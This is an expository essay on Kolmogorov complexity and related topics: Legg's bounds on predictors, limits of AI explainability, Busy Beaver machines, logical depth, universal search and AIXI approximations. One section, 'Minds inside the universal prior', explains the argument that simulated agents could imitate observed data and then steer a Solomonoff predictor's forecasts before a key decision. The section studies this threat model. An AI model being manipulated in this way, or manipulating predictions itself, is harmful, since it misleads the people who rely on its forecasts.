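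Storing the number is therefore feasible. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, which leaves room for a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to nearly 8 million. The obstacle is finding the number, because no program can calculate it from n. If one could, the predictor could contain that program and the value of n instead of the number. For large n, the predictor would then be much shorter than the lower bound allows.

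Some individual sequences require a long predictor. Legg constructs sequences of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The lower bound does not imply this, because it would still hold if every sequence had a short predictor of its own and only the whole collection required a long one.

The construction starts with a combined predictor that copies the guess of whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far. It stores the number of valid predictors among the programs shorter than n bits, so it can detect when it has found them all. Applying the diagonal construction to the combined predictor produces a sequence on which the short predictor it is copying is always wrong. If there are 100 short predictors, then after the combined predictor has found them all, the lowest number of mistakes among them rises at least once every 100 symbols, so every one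 of them makes infinitely many mistakes.

### Predictors that no theory can certify

Legg's last theorem adapts Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. By Chaitin's theorem, every theory that proves only truths has a limit such that it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that limit. Chaitin explains in *Goedel's Theorem and Information* that Hilbert required a formal theory to have an objective test of whether a proof is valid, so a computer can check proofs. A program can therefore go through all possible proofs and list every theorem. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, Chaitin (1974) measured the difficulty of proving theorems partly by the number of bits of axioms they require.

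The ceiling depends on the size of the theory. If 5,000 bits are enough to list a theory's theorems, and the code that searches the list takes another 500, the theory cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 5,500. An added axiom stating that a particular string has a complexity above 9,000 would allow such a proof, but the axiom has to include the string, which adds thousands of bits to the theory.

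Legg's version searches for a proof that some program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. When the search finds one, it runs that program, so the search and the program together act as a predictor. Suppose the theory and the search code take 900 bits and n is 2,000. Stating n takes about 20 bits, so the predictor is about 920 bits long. But the lower bound requires it to be close to 2,000 bits long, so the theory contains no such proof. Beyond some value of n, no theory of this size can prove that any particular program is such a predictor.

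Legg states the theorem for consistent theories, but the argument needs the stronger assumption that the theory proves only true statements. A consistent theory might prove a false claim about some short program, and the search would then stop at that program without any contradiction.

He estimates that the limit is "in the order of 1000" for reasonable theories and machines, but shows no calculation. Shen estimated that the limit in Chaitin's theorem is at most 100,000 bits. Both figures depend on how the chosen machine encodes programs, so they are poor measures of a theory's strength.

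Legg infers that very powerful predictors cannot be discovered mathematically and that their development must eventually become mainly experimental. But experiments cannot identify them either, because no finite test can rule out that a predictor will later make infinitely many mistakes, even if it has been right a billion times.

The theorem also allows proofs of weaker guarantees. For example, a theory can prove that a particular finite list contains a good predictor, where the list has one copy of the stored-number program for each possible value of the number, but it cannot prove which copy works. Legg proves a broad guarantee for one specific short program, and that proof changes the meaning of his lower bound.

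### The sequences that require long predictors

This short program is a predictor of fixed length. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It discards those that contradict the data or have not yet printed the next symbol. From the rest, it picks the first in a fixed order that puts shorter programs first, and predicts the next symbol that program printed.

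The predictor learns any sequence, however complex, if some program for it prints the nth symbol within 2^n steps for every n past some point. If that program is a billion bits long, the predictor starts to consider it after a billion symbols and eventually settles on a correct program.

A sequence that this predictor cannot learn must therefore be extremely slow to compute. Every program for it takes more steps than the schedule allows infinitely often. At the hundredth symbol, the schedule allows about 10^30 steps, which would take 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute". He adds that the proof would work equally well with a faster-growing schedule, such as 2^(2^n) steps, so the sequences that the predictor cannot learn can be made even slower to compute.

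This greatly reduces the practical importance of the lower bound. A predictor needs about n bits to learn all sequences of complexity up to n, but a fixed number of bits is enough if we exclude those that nobody could compute in practice. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes that there is "no hope" for a usable algorithm that can learn any computable data. This is true, but "any computable data" includes sequences that no existing computer could produce beyond the first few dozen symbols.

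The short predictor is itself useless in practice. After n symbols, there are about 2^(n+1) programs to run for 2^(n+1) steps each, so one guess takes about

2^(n+1) × 2^(n+1) = 2^(2n+2) steps

At n = 50, this is about 5 × 10^30 steps, or 160,000 years on the same computer. By then the predictor has considered only programs of up to 50 bits. To consider a program of 1,000 bits, it needs 1,000 symbols of data, and the number of steps for a single guess is then 603 digits long.

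### Whether capable AI must be complex

Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, because such an agent has to predict which actions will be rewarded. He concludes that very powerful agents of this kind must be complex. This follows if "very powerful" means able to learn every sequence up to a high complexity, including those that take longer than a human lifetime to compute. Learning languages, sciences and trades does not require predicting such sequences, so the conclusion does not follow for an agent that can learn these.

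A defender of the extrapolation could reply that the short predictor succeeds only by using far more time than the source of its data. If both have the same time limit, the lower bound holds again. A predictor that takes one second per guess fails on its own diagonal sequence, which takes only slightly more than a second per symbol to compute. So if a one-second predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n that can be computed at this slightly slower rate, it must be about n bits long. Similarly, Legg says that his proof also works for complexity measures that include running time. He suggests that restricting both the predictor and the source may be the way forward, and he expects the analysis to be much harder.

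This reply shows that every practical predictor fails on some sequences that are practical to compute. The proof constructs these sequences from the predictor's own code. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could do the same, but there is no reason to expect weather records or English sentences to have this form. The proof therefore doesn't establish how long a program must be to predict the weather or English well.

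In practice, a longer program can be far faster. One that already contains a dictionary and a grammar can predict English without searching through all possible programs. This is a plausible reason to expect capable systems to be large, but it is separate from Legg's theorem, which allows the predictor unlimited time.

### Whether AI must become harder to interpret

Legg's bound applies to a learning program before it has seen any data. He describes the extra length as special information that a predictor cannot learn by observing the sequence. Some people argue from his theorem that AI systems must become harder to interpret as they improve, because better predictors must be more complex. They confuse a learning program with what it learns, and their argument also has the problem of extremely slow sequences.

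The hard-to-interpret parts of a neural network are mostly the numerical weights set during training, and the information in them comes largely from the data. The training program can be short even when the trained network is huge, just as the short predictor for repeating sequences can pick up a million random bits. A trained network with fixed weights is a predictor in Legg's sense, but it does not learn every sequence up to some high complexity, so the theorem does not explain its size.

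Length is also an unreliable guide to how hard something is to understand. A telephone directory has high complexity, because no short program can print all the numbers, but anyone can see how it works. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can be written in a few lines, but nobody knows whether it will stop.

A better argument starts from the trained system and asks how short a complete description of its behaviour can be. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any desired accuracy. They prove that, apart from small terms,

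log loss + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output, given the input

The proof uses the connection between probabilities and codes. The explanation is enough to calculate the system's probabilities, which define a code in which the correct output takes as many bits as the system's log loss. The explanation and the codeword together describe the output, so their total length cannot be much less than the output's complexity.

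If the correct answer to a question has a complexity of 5,000 bits, given the question, and the system's log loss on it is 200 bits, then a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds needs at least about 4,800 bits, or roughly 700 characters of plain text. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use.

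This argument is sounder than the one from Legg's theorem, because it applies to ordinary tasks and to the system after training. But for a single answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because an answer's complexity cannot exceed its length by more than a constant.

Treating many questions as one long input gives a stronger result. If a system answers a million questions, and each answer contains 10 bits that neither the questions nor the log loss accounts for, a complete description of the system must be about 10 million bits long, about the length of a 200,000-word book. A system that correctly answers questions about many unrelated facts cannot have a short complete description, because the description has to contain those facts.

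The inequality also limits how much longer an explanation must become as a system improves. If the log loss in the single-question example falls from 200 bits to 100, the minimum length of the explanation rises by only 100 bits. It rises much more only if the system takes on more complex tasks. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment, and they treat the claim that no short program can write text well as a hypothesis.

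Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. He proves that an explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, because functions that agree on every input are the same function and so have the same complexity. A single disagreement among billions of inputs would satisfy the theorem, so the result does not show that simple explanations must be badly wrong.

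For some functions, the error does have to be large. If a model's answers form a random table, any much simpler explanation gets many of them wrong. Rao also finds that, for functions that vary smoothly, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 regions for two variables and 10^20 for twenty. But this result applies to the whole class of smooth functions, and a particular one may be much easier to explain, such as the sum of twenty numbers, which takes one line.

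Rao shows that explanations of a small region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. A bank's lending model might use hundreds of variables, yet its decisions about applicants similar to a particular person might depend almost entirely on whether their debts exceed half of their income. This rule could be accurate for those applicants and wrong for others. Neither Rao's theorem nor Suzuki and Wang's rules out finding such explanations as models grow.

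## Short programs that produce universes and minds

A program cannot print a string much more complex than itself, and by Legg's theorem it cannot learn every sequence much more complex than itself. Neither limit restricts how long a short program can run or how much can happen while it runs. The Busy Beaver function gives the longest time a machine of a given size can run before it stops, and its values quickly become enormous as the size increases.

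### The Busy Beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, run for ever when started on a tape of zeros, and the rest eventually halt. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the machines that halt takes before it does so.

No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem for these machines. One could run an n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. Any number larger than S(n) would also work for this test, so no computable function can exceed S(n) for every n.

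The machines have very short descriptions. The rule table of an n-state machine has 2n entries, one for each combination of state and scanned symbol. Each entry either halts the machine or gives one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of n next states, so there are 4n + 1 possible entries. With five states there are 21^10 possible tables, so 44 bits can specify any of them.

| States | Bits to specify the rules | Longest run that halts |
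|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that takes 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this number was the maximum. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof.

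There are nearly 17 trillion five-state tables, but many contain rules that the machine never uses. The proof fills in a rule only when the machine first uses it, which reduces the number of cases to 181,385,789. Simulation is enough for the machines that halt. The proof shows that most of the difficult remaining ones run for ever by finding, for each, a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave.

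Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. The collaboration checked the whole argument with Coq, software that verifies every step of a formal proof.

### Six states

The last row of the table uses Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 2↑↑↑5 is the value of a tower of twos, in which each two is the exponent of the one below it. The number of twos in that tower is the value of a smaller tower, which has 65,536 twos.

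A contributor known as mxdys established this bound in June 2025, nine days after setting the previous record, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the same machine as the champion in November 2026.

Shawn Ligocki, an earlier record holder, explained how such machines work in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, a 2025 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The machine applies a fast-growing function to a number, divides the result by some small number, and either halts or repeats the process depending on the remainder. The function is multiplication for the five-state champion, exponentiation for the 2022 six-state record, and tetration, or repeated exponentiation, for the current one.

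Finding the exact value of S(6) would require determining whether each six-state machine halts. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 remained on mxdys's list of unsolved machines. One of the hard cases, called Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to appear about equally often, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody has proved it.

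AI systems now help with this work. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a system built by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge found and formally proved rules that describe many steps at once for 11 six-state machines. No one yet knows whether those machines halt.

### Machines that set theory cannot settle

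Larger machines can encode mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Its rules fit in 333 bits, or about 42 characters of plain text.

Another machine goes through every proof in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because that would prove ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If the machine has n states, a consistent ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) either. Given that value, ZF could prove that the machine was still running after S(n) steps and therefore would never halt.

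BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the successive records for the smallest known Turing machine that ZF cannot prove halts or runs forever. The first, which Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built in 2016 from a different mathematical statement, had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was 432. Four more records followed in October 2026, two of them found with the help of ChatGPT, and the last was 215. The rules of a 215-state machine take about 4,200 bits to write down.

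The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it was at most 20. After the six-state records of 2025, he suggested that he might lower that bound to 7, 8 or 9, though he told a reader, "Truthfully I have no idea."

Yudkowsky asked a related question in *Complexity and Intelligence* in 2008. If humanity grew into a civilisation with infinite space and time, what is the largest n for which it would ever agree on the Busy Beaver number S(n)? He guessed 15, or maybe 20, but "surely not 100". The largest known value was S(4) when he wrote this, and as of 2026 it is S(5).

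The results about set theory don't settle his question, because the known barrier is at 215 states, well above 100, and a civilisation could also adopt stronger axioms. Anyone who trusts ZF believes that the 215-state machine never halts. But for every stronger theory of this kind, there are machines that it can't prove either halt or run forever. The wiki lists one with 493 states for a theory that adds axioms about very large infinite sets.

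Yudkowsky excluded 100 because he thought that fewer than 100 states would be enough to encode a civilisation as capable as the one trying to agree, so some machines of that size would be too hard for it. Nobody has built such a machine, so this is only a guess. The difficulty of the six-state machines makes even 15 look optimistic, and if Aaronson's lower guess is right, proving the value of S(15) would require axioms beyond ZF.

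### A universe in 500 bits

Yudkowsky's main example of a short program with a large result is the universe. He imagined a program that starts from the laws of physics and simulates all of space and time, including every quantum branch. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch. He put the complexity of the whole at "500 bits, or whatever the size of the true laws of physics" might be. Stars, species and civilisations add nothing to this figure, because they follow from the laws.

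500 bits is probably too low, since it is only about 62 characters of plain text. The Standard Model of particle physics has about 19 constants that no known theory explains, and writing them all to ten digits takes about 630 bits. A deeper theory might let us derive them. Either way, the example would work almost as well with 50,000 bits.

The other assumptions matter more. The laws of physics must be computable, at least to any accuracy that makes a difference. Yudkowsky cites signs that the universe is effectively discrete, and if it isn't, he would calculate it to an immense number of digits. The initial state must also have a short description. If the universe had begun with its particles in random positions, the program would have to list those positions.

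A program that includes every branch doesn't have to specify how random events turned out. If only one branch is real, each quantum event with two equally likely outcomes adds about one bit to the program's length, and the total becomes enormous. The program also needs far more memory and time than any computer inside the universe could provide, but Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on either.

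Yudkowsky also bet that some halting machine with about 15 states, whose rules would take only 178 bits, contains a civilisation far larger than anything in the visible universe. The Busy Beaver results make this easier to believe, because they prove that tiny machines can run for long enough. But a long run is not enough to produce life. The record machines that people have analysed do repetitive arithmetic, and nobody has found anything like a mind in one.

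### The cost of locating a planet

A single planet can have a higher complexity than the universe that contains it. A program that prints the universe needs only the laws, but a program that prints just the Earth must also specify where the Earth is.

The same thing happens with strings. A short program can print every string of a million bits in order, but picking out one record of a million coin tosses from that list nearly always takes about a million bits. In general,

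K(part) ≤ K(whole) + bits needed to locate the part + a constant

The number of bits needed to locate the Earth depends heavily on the quantum branches. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so about 330 bits can pick out one cubic metre at one particular second. If this were all of space and the laws allowed only one history, the Earth's complexity would be only a few hundred bits greater than the universe's.

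Yudkowsky says that locating the Earth takes about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms. That is plausible only if there are many branches, because locating it would then require specifying the outcomes of the random events that made it different from its counterparts in other branches.

Some parts take few bits to locate because they have a short description. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the one with the highest score. The scoring rule identifies the winner, so the winner's complexity is hardly more than the program's. Picking out an arbitrary organism by its number would take up to about 146 more bits.

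A single mind may therefore have far higher complexity than the civilisation it belongs to, although the civilisation is more powerful. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to argue against the idea that greater complexity means greater intelligence.

In 1997, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an even more general program that runs every possible program. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on, so each program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. If any program computes our universe, Schmidhuber's program does too, along with every other computable universe. It doesn't need to contain the laws of any of them.

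A program that prints only our universe would have to specify which of the programs to keep. This takes about as many bits as that program's length, or 500 in Yudkowsky's example. The laws of physics then serve as our universe's address in the output of Schmidhuber's program.

### A simple program for a complicated proof

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected in the comments that Kolmogorov complexity might be the wrong measure both for everyday complexity and for Occam's razor. A short program can go through all formal proofs in order and print the first one that proves Fermat's Last Theorem. The program needs only the axioms, a proof checker and a statement of the theorem, so the proof it prints has low Kolmogorov complexity. The reader thought this complexity would be much less than the length of the essay, but no mathematician who saw the proof would call it simple.

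The objection is right about everyday complexity. K does not include the enormous search that produced the proof, whereas logical depth, explained in the next section, takes running time into account. The objection is weaker against Solomonoff's version of Occam's razor, because his prior applies to hypotheses about how data arose. "A program searched for this proof" is a simple hypothesis about the proof's origin, however hard the proof is to read.

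The example also supports Yudkowsky's view that short programs can be powerful. If Fermat's statement were replaced with any other that follows from the axioms, the same program would find a proof, given enough time.

### Minds inside the universal prior

Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program, including any that simulate universes with intelligent inhabitants. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

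The first premise is that some short programs produce intelligent life. Xu points to Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules for turning cells on a grid on and off produce very rich results. He thinks agents with goals are quite likely to appear somewhere in such a universe.

The second premise is that some of these agents care about what happens in other universes and realise that people there may use the universal prior to make decisions. A program in the prior must include a rule for turning its simulated universe into a sequence of symbols, such as "print the state of this cell at every step". The agents can work out which places the simplest rules would read, and then control what appears there.

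The agents would first reproduce the data that the people in another universe have already seen. As long as the copy is accurate, their program keeps its weight. Just before an important decision, the agents would change the next symbols to influence it. If their program had most of the remaining weight, the mixture would make the prediction they wanted.

### How the bit-counting works

Whether the agents succeed depends on the length of their program. A program that simulates our universe and prints the actual signal from a camera on Earth might need 930 bits: 500 for the laws of physics, 330 for the camera's location and 100 for turning light into symbols.

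A rival program might need 400 bits for the laws of the agents' universe and 50 for a simple rule that reads its output. If the agents imitate 2^k different data sequences, picking out the copy of our data takes another k bits, for a total of 450 + k.

If k is 460, the rival program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one and has about a million times its weight. If k is 500, the honest program outweighs the rival by the same factor. These lengths are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on the number of sequences the agents have to imitate.

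Supporters of the argument expect k to be small. The honest program has to pick out the camera from every location in the universe, including vast regions of empty space. The agents can ignore nearly all of these locations and imitate only sequences that someone is about to use for an important decision.

Critics reply that a program could use the same shortcut without also having to simulate agents who want to interfere. It could simulate our universe, search for important prediction problems and print the data from one of them. Supporters answer that this program would need an explicit definition of "important", which might have to specify the version of the universal prior that the decision-makers use. Agents could work this out for themselves, so a program that simulates them would not have to include it.

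The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a definition of an important prediction problem is shorter than a program that produces beings who can recognise such a problem. Nobody knows either length. The comparison also depends on the choice of universal machine, and the agents would have to guess which machine their targets had chosen.

Even if the agents' program is shorter, they cannot keep making the mixture's predictions wrong indefinitely. If the honest program is 930 bits long, the regret bound implies that the mixture makes at most 930 wrong or undecided predictions. But the bound counts every mistake equally, and a single mistake could be disastrous if an important decision depended on it.

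### The debate since 2016

Nobody can run the full Solomonoff mixture, so the practical danger is unclear. A predictor with a realistic time limit could not simulate a universe long enough to produce life. Such a limit would exclude both the agents' program and the straightforward simulation of our universe. The argument could still apply to a practical predictor that reasoned about such agents without simulating their whole history.

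David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Whatever prior an AI used, it might think it was probably in a simulation whose creators wanted to influence its decisions. If the argument works in this form, counting program lengths for the universal prior cannot settle it. The question becomes how seriously a reasoner should take the possibility that someone is simulating it.

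Cole Wyeth became more sympathetic to Christiano's argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction has no built-in preference for worlds in which a computer is running the predictor. Wyeth considers this unreasonable, because anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and he thinks the omission could let outside agents interfere. He still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

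Wyeth's post is the most recent of the ten on LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page. The others include Charlie Steiner's 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

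## Running time: what program size leaves out

K does not measure running time, so a string that takes a moment to compute can have the same K as one that takes billions of years. Several researchers have added running time to the theory.

### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett looks for a measure of complexity that is high for a living thing and low for a crystal or a gas. K is low for the crystal, whose atoms repeat a simple pattern, but highest for the gas, because the positions of its particles have no short description.

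Bennett defines an object's logical depth as, roughly, the time its shortest program takes to run. A crystal is shallow because a short loop can quickly print a description of it. A gas is shallow too, because its shortest program contains the particles' positions and only has to copy them out. Bennett considers a fossil deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, which a short program would have to simulate.

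He rejects several other measures. A vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy (energy available to do work) than a human body. Two samples of powder from the same smashed piece of glass share a lot of information because their broken surfaces match, but smashing the glass with a hammer takes only a moment.

Using only the shortest program makes the definition unstable. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes a century to print a string and a 1,001-bit program takes a second. The string would count as very deep, but a slightly different universal machine could make the fast program the shorter one. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts that Bennett considered allowing programs up to a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest.

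The version in *Complexity in the Universe* uses all the programs for an object. Suppose a universal machine runs a program made of coin tosses, as in the definition of Ω. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

With b = 20, a random program that prints x has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within t steps. Bennett compares this to a statistical test, in which we reject the hypothesis that x arose quickly because that would be less likely than tossing 20 tails in a row.

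Depth is different from age. The isotopes in an old rock may record a billion years, but the rock is shallow if a computer can simulate its ageing quickly. Under the slow growth law, a fast process is also very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. For example, a single bacterium's descendants can soon fill a bottle of nutrient, but the full bottle is hardly deeper than the first bacterium.

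It is hard to show that any particular object is deep. The second million digits of pi seem a good candidate, since the known short programs for them are slow, but Bennett points out that nobody has proved that they are deep. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the previous section is another candidate, because the short program that finds it has to do an enormous search.

### Levin's universal search

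In 1973 Levin described a general method for solving problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. His universal search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length L a fraction 2^−L of the total time, and checks every answer they print until it finds a correct one. Levin recalls that he got the idea from the way Kolmogorov and Solomonoff had used a universal machine to define complexity.

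If a program of length L solves the problem in t steps, it will have had enough time once the whole search has taken 2^L · t steps. Therefore, leaving aside the time for checking answers and switching between programs,

time for universal search ≤ 2^L · t

The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the number to be factored, so universal search is at most a constant factor slower than the best factoring program, even though nobody knows what that program is. *Universal Search* (2003) presents it as a way to write down a nearly optimal factoring algorithm today, but warns that the constant could be very large.

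The table shows the bound for programs that solve a problem in a million steps. The times are for a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Steps for universal search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10^18 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 10^24 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 10^30 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10^36 | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of plain text, and each further character multiplies the time by 256.

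In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) studied whether this exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial. If it could, every problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve, which most computer scientists believe is false. This would follow because a program that prints a puzzle's answer is only slightly longer than the answer, so universal search would find any n-bit answer in a polynomial number of steps.

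Hutter found an algorithm that is only about five times slower than the fastest program for a problem, plus a very large fixed amount of time. It considers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven limit on their running time, and it has to search through all possible proofs to find them.

### Counting time in bits

The logarithm of the bound on universal search is L + log₂ t. Levin used this sum to define a version of Kolmogorov complexity that includes time:

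Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂ t : U(p) = x within t steps }

For a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps, the program's length plus log₂ of its running time is about 120 bits, because log₂ of a million is about 20. Universal search would take about 2^120 steps to reach this program, or about 10^36, as shown in the table.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. The program that prints x directly gives an upper limit on Kt, so only finitely many combinations of program and running time need checking. Doubling a program's running time adds only one bit to its total, so a short program can have a low total even if it is quite slow. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search* that there may be good reasons to favour short programs over fast ones, or the reverse, and they analyse searches that make this trade-off differently.

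Schmidhuber used the same idea to define the speed prior, in which doubling a program's running time halves its weight. In the universal prior, running time has no effect on the weight. He derives the speed prior from universal search in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. The outputs that take the search more than t steps to compute have a total probability of about 1/t.

Schmidhuber argued that a programmer who wanted to compute every possible universe would do so as efficiently as possible, so observers should expect to be in a universe that is quick to compute. Yudkowsky's 500-bit program for our universe would then have very little weight, because it simulates a rapidly growing number of quantum branches. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber predicts that large-scale quantum computing will not work well, since it would require exponentially growing computational resources. A successful large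 quantum computer would be evidence against this theory of our universe, but the speed prior could still be useful for prediction.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls the speed prior more practical than Solomonoff's. But its implementation still has to limit the length and running time of the programs, and its results are not guaranteed to approach the full speed prior.

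### Agents with limited time

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the resulting reward. AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overestimate their reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Running every program of up to l bits for t steps each takes about t · 2^l steps per decision. With 100-bit programs and a million steps for each, one decision takes about 10^36 steps. With programs of up to a kilobyte, the number of steps has more than 2,400 digits.

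Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical agent by replacing AIXI's programs with a much narrower set of hypotheses. Their agent, described in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, final version 2011), predicts each bit of its experience from a limited number of recent bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many recent bits to use. For example, one tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, but the last two bits if it is a 0.

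There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, and more than 200 billion that use at most the last six. Context-tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. At each point in the tree, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to using one more earlier bit. Each new bit changes only the points along one path, so a depth of five requires six updates per bit. The prior gives more weight to smaller trees, just as AIXI's gives more weight to shorter programs.

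The agent chooses an action by using this mixture to simulate possible futures 2 to 12 steps ahead, running more simulations of actions that have gone well so far. This is a form of Monte Carlo search, which estimates the value of an action from random samples instead of working through every possibility.

The agent learned each game from experience on a workstation with eight processor cores. It needed 500,000 cycles of experience and about four seconds of search per move to play tic-tac-toe almost optimally against an opponent who moved at random. Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, took five million cycles but only a tenth of a second per decision.

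The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could detect only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound, because these would require trees too large to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Agents that learn games from screen images have since mostly used neural networks.

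### Whether a short search program makes intelligence easy

Some people conclude that general intelligence must be simple in principle, because a short search program could find it. The search would run every possible program on a test of intelligence for a very long time and keep the one with the best score. Legg's fixed-size predictor, which eventually learns any sequence that is not extremely slow to compute, supports the same conclusion.

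The claim is true but has almost no practical use, because the constant factor includes all the difficulty of finding the program. If the shortest program that does well on the test is a megabyte long, the factor 2^L has about 2.4 million digits. The search also needs a test that is quick to run and hard to cheat. Factoring has one, since anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, but there is no such test for running a hospital well.

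Learning can reduce the factor by making the solution shorter to describe. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber reports that reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster, which is equivalent to removing about 10 bits from the program.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove a general version of this result. For a solution h and training data D, the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

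log₂ speed-up = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the number of bits that the data save in describing the solution. In the example of the 100-bit program, suppose that training saves 80 bits. The search then takes about 10^12 steps instead of 10^36, which an ordinary processor can perform in minutes.

Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the source of the data. A source with a 20-bit description can therefore make the search at most about a million times faster, however much data it produces. A short search program can be practical only if it gets most of the bits it lacks from a complex source of data.

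They extend the theory to AI agents based on large language models, which generate a chain of reasoning before answering. Their results apply only to tasks whose solutions an agent can check. They warn that a system with unlimited computing power could solve such tasks by brute force without learning anything, so they recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation.

### Efficient prediction and cryptography

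Some patterns are quick to generate but very hard to find, and cryptography depends on them. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that turns a random key, for example of 256 bits, into a much longer string. A million bits of its output may have a complexity of a few thousand bits, which cover the key and the generator's code. Solomonoff induction would therefore make at most a few thousand wrong or undecided predictions.

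But if the generator is secure, no fast predictor can do noticeably better than guessing at random. Trying every key could take 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. The search for the short program is a long computation, but the program itself prints the output quickly, so the output is not deep in Bennett's sense.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It is small for the output of a pseudorandom generator and large for nearly all truly random strings. A fast, reliable algorithm for estimating it would therefore distinguish the two and break the generator.

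A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that such functions exist if and only if every fast algorithm for K^t fails on a noticeable fraction of strings. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but secure private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible exactly when they do.

*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves a similar result for compression. One-way functions exist if and only if some source quickly produces samples that are hard, on average, to compress to nearly their shortest length.

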